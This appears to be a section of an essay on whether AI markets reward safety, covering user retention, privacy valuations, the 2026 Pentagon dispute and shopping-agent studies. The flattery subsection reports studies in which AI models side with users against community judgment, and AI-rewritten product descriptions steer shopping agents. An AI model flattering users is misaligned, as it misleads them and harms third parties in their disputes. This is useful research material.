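A market can work badly even when agents bear the losses from their own mistakes. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms run by language models sell the same product for 365 simulated days, and customers buy from the cheapest firm they can see. Firms that go bankrupt bear their own losses, but the language models still failed to keep prices sustainable on their own. Adding firms designed to stabilise prices reduced bankruptcies, but even with three of them, and with each customer seeing only one firm, the bankruptcy rate was between 13% and 20%.

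In the contest for the website, a developer who needs 21 days can promise 14 and lose nothing. Bankruptcy can discourage such exaggeration, though, if agents have to back their claims with money. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system in which agents bid for the right to handle a task and pay what they bid. An agent that bids 6 for work that brings in 5 loses 1 every time it wins, so savings of 20 will cover only 20 such wins. The paper proves that, if tasks recur and their payoffs are stable, agents that overbid eventually go broke, and the surviving bids move towards what the best available agent is worth.

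## What real users have chosen

The customers in those experiments were simulated people or fixed payment rules. There is also evidence from real users about several quantities in the evolutionary models, including perceived payoff, how strongly choices respond to differences in it, and switching costs. Much of this evidence is what people say they would do, and little of it concerns safety directly.

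### Flattery and repeat use

A flattering design can spread if users rate it above a franker one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two preregistered experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had told to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

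| Flattering AI compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants rated the flattering AI higher on quality, trust and likely reuse, all of which relate to perceived payoff. The drop in willingness to apologise or make amends is partly a negative externality, because the other person in the quarrel has no say in which assistant the user picks. Participants called the AI objective or fair about equally often in both conditions, so they seem to have noticed little of the flattery.

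The experiments probably overstate the advantage of flattery over ordinary frankness. The critical AI in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and some participants may have disliked being condemned. A neutral AI might have scored closer to the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues also asked about future use after a single session and did not observe whether anyone came back.

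Users who wanted a franker assistant may have had little choice, and selection can't favour frankness if hardly any design on the market offers it. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did on general requests for advice. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had ruled against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

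In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after a public backlash against the model's flattery. In August, the company replaced GPT-4o, and users protested at losing it. The April complaints suggest that flattery can become blatant enough to lower perceived payoff. The August protest is harder to interpret, because people may have missed the model's flattery, its general tone or what they were used to, which would be a switching cost. In both cases users put pressure on the developer by complaining, which the evolutionary models leave out because their users can only stay or switch.

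### What people would pay for

Privacy is a kind of safety that mostly benefits the user who pays for it. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, which differed in price and in the provider's practices for handling conversations. Zou, who works at the company Profound, used these choices to estimate how much users would pay per month to avoid each practice.

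| Practice avoided | Value per month |
|---|---|
| People at the provider or elsewhere reading conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Use of conversations to train the model | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human readers rose to $15.24.

Zou's formula for the probability of choosing a plan has the same form as the Fermi rule, so the results also give a rough estimate of selection intensity. A price difference of $1 a month changed the probability by about one percentage point, which corresponds to a β of about 0.04 per dollar. At that β, a plan that costs $10 a month less than an otherwise identical one attracts only 60% of users. People may choose more carefully when they spend their own money, but if the estimate is roughly right, a modest advantage in privacy or price would shift market shares slowly.

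The survey is also evidence about q, the fraction of the harm that users notice. Over 80% of users said they were concerned about how providers use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on them, and only 18% had ever paid for a more private plan. Suppose that avoiding training is worth $2.97 to the 40% who know the policy, and that the rest ignore it. The average perceived value is then about $1.19, so a private plan that costs $2 more would seem overpriced to the average user but worth it to a fully informed one.

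Users who knew the privacy policy took, on average, 0.34 more of five protective measures, such as deleting their history, than similar users who didn't. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures. Zou concludes that lack of information is the main obstacle to users protecting themselves, but people who look up a privacy policy may be more likely to protect themselves anyway.

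People seem more willing to pay when the protection is certain. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak from a personalised AI service. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who chose to use the AI bid more than that. According to the paper, real labels may be unable to give such a strong guarantee. The result fits the prediction that safety sells when users bear the harm and can see it, with q close to 1.

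Trust may matter more for whether people pay than for how much. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for AI agents. Among those willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict the amount. This is a correlation with trust in AI generally, so it doesn't show that a company could charge more for a safer agent.

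None of these studies measures what users would pay to protect strangers, which is w in the model of shared harm and a large part of d in Lewis-Sandy's model. A user who would pay $11.20 to stop strangers from reading a conversation might pay nothing to stop an assistant from writing fake reviews.

### The reaction to the Pentagon dispute

In late February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which makes Claude, for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then accepted a Pentagon contract. On 28 February, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported.

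In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on the Saturday as on the Friday. Over four days, uninstalls averaged three times the rate of the previous month. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and by another 51% on the Saturday. On 2 March, they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

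The effect on ChatGPT's total use was much smaller. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Visits to its website fell more, by 17% from a week earlier. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

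Users were reacting to what the companies had done, since neither assistant had suddenly become safer or more dangerous. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. The amendment would also address the company's conduct, and would not make ChatGPT's advice more honest or its agents more careful.

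The episode is some evidence that users weigh harm to others, since people left ChatGPT over something that didn't affect the answers they got. But some of them may have been expressing political loyalty, and a market that rewards admirable companies doesn't necessarily reward safe designs. For example, a company could refuse a military contract and still sell an assistant that flatters its users.

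Claude's growth lasted beyond the first weeks. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports card data on about 28 million American consumers, among whom the number paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. The dispute probably doesn't explain all of this growth, which began in January, before the blacklisting. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by adding a feature that lets people import what another assistant has learned about them.

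In other markets, reactions to a company's conduct weaken over time but can last for months. *Consuming Values* (2026) tracked spending after firms took positions on social issues. In the first month, the change in spending was about 19 percentage points more favourable in groups that fully agreed with the firm than in groups that fully disagreed. This gap shrank by about half over ten months. If AI users behave similarly, good conduct raises a design's perceived payoff for a limited time. In a market with a tipping share, that can change the final outcome only if the design passes the tipping share before the effect wears off.

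### How easily users leave

The broadest view of switching among paying consumers comes from the card data that Egan and colleagues used to estimate yearly retention at 20% to 45%. According to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026), the researchers started with 174 million American consumers and kept only months in which a person made at least 20 card transactions, which left 82 million people. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers in this sample paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The data exclude free users and company accounts.

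Customers switched more around major model releases, which suggests that they respond to new capabilities. But the retention figures don't measure how many left for a rival, because some customers presumably went back to a free version or stopped using AI.

The bank PNC describes its own figures much more positively. In its data, the average AI subscription lasts seven months, and its report describes subscriptions as "getting stickier", according to CBS News. The two sets of figures are closer than these descriptions suggest. The table converts both sets to monthly customer losses, assuming that customers leave at a constant rate, and adds the best results from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and other users access to hundreds of models.

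| Users covered | Reported figure | Implied loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who pay an AI provider by card | 20% to 45% remain after a year | 6% to 13% |
| American households in PNC's data that pay for AI | Average subscription lasts seven months | About 14% |
| OpenRouter users in two of the most loyal groups | About 40% active in month five | About 17% |

The OpenRouter figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of over 100 trillion tokens of use, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. It groups each model's users by the month they started. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had found the first model that could do a particular job, built their systems around it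 and had little reason to switch.

That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that switching becomes harder the more people use a model. But the researchers did not observe the jobs, and early users may have been more committed from the start. The figures also track individual models, so someone who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor would count as lost, even if the successor had the same safety limits. Retention by developer or by type of safeguard would be a better measure of how a design spreads.

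Users may rarely compare models even when switching is easy. OpenRouter's customers can reach many models through one service, but *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications used two or more in its latest month of data. Rare comparisons would slow selection even if k, the switching cost, were close to zero.

Individuals spread their use more widely. In Zou's survey, four in five had tried a second assistant, and 43% used different assistants as their main tool for different tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%, but Claude was the main choice for 33% of coding tasks. In the simplest evolutionary models, each user has one design. But if people choose separately for each task, a safe assistant could dominate the market for medical questions, for example, while a less careful one dominates the market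 for jokes.

Studies disagree about how much price affects users' choices. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower got only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and took this as a sign that users care little about price. But more expensive models are often more capable, which would hide the effect of price. The model that Egan and colleagues fitted to card payments suggests that users are substantially sensitive to price.

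### When an AI agent does the shopping

If people let AI agents shop for them, the agent's judgement replaces the user's perceived payoff. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study how agents choose. Each agent saw eight versions of a product, such as a stapler or a fitness watch, and had to buy one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied positions on the page, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

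The agent's choices depended heavily on the model behind it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. If every shopper switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4, the watch's share would rise by about 20 percentage points, even if the watch and people's opinions of it stayed the same. Among the staplers, some products got no sales.

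The agents also responded to a product's position on the page, which shouldn't matter. With everything else equal, the odds of choosing a product in the top row were about 3.4 times the odds of choosing one directly below it for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position did not remove the effect. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and product shares changed substantially.

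These errors differ from the random mistakes that β describes. When a million people misjudge a product independently, their errors partly cancel out, but a million copies of one agent tend to make the same error. In the evolutionary models, the effective number of users shrinks to the number of different agents, and an update to one agent can have the same effect as a large share of users changing their minds.

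Sellers can exploit this. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents. One round of rewriting significantly raised the product's share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. A seller of an unsafe product might find it cheaper to improve the description than the product. The experiment did not test this, since its products didn't differ in safety. Its agents also date from 2025.

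### What market share leaves open

According to figures in The American Bazaar, ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell from 50% in January 2026 to 46% at the end of May, when Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that Claude's share in the United States more than tripled. Someone who considers Claude the safer design might see this as evidence that users select for safety.

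In the replicator equation, an assistant's growth depends on how its total perceived payoff compares with its rivals', so growth alone doesn't show that users value its safety. Suppose a safe assistant grows from 10% to 20% of a market in one time unit. The ratio of its users to everyone else's rises from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so its perceived payoff must have been higher than its rivals' by ln(2.25), or about 0.8, on average. That advantage could come entirely from its safety, or it could combine a gain of 1.8 from better coding with a loss of 1 from refusals that users dislike. In the second case, its safety limits are slowing its growth, and a rival that copied its coding ability without the limits would grow faster.

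Other influences, such as capability and price, move market share in the same way. Capability clearly matters, given how much of Claude's use is coding. Participants in Zou's experiment named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that if people see chatbots as interchangeable, pricing and integration with other products may decide which companies keep their customers.

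An assistant can spread without users preferring it. Zou found that only 28% of Microsoft Copilot users on paid plans pay for the plan themselves, while an employer or school provides it for the rest. An employer that buys an office package with an assistant included may never have compared assistants. Free offers have a similar effect. Aubakirova and colleagues link a sudden broadening in the use of xAI's models in November 2025 to a promotion that made one of them free in certain apps.

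To isolate the effect of safety, a study has to change it and hold everything else constant. Kireyev's comparison of refusals with answers to nearly identical requests comes close, but it measures only whether the user sends another message. A developer could give a random half of new subscribers a version with stricter limits, at the same price and with the same abilities, and then compare renewals and recommendations. Telling a random half of each group about the limits would also show whether users who seem not to value safety are indifferent to it or unaware of it.
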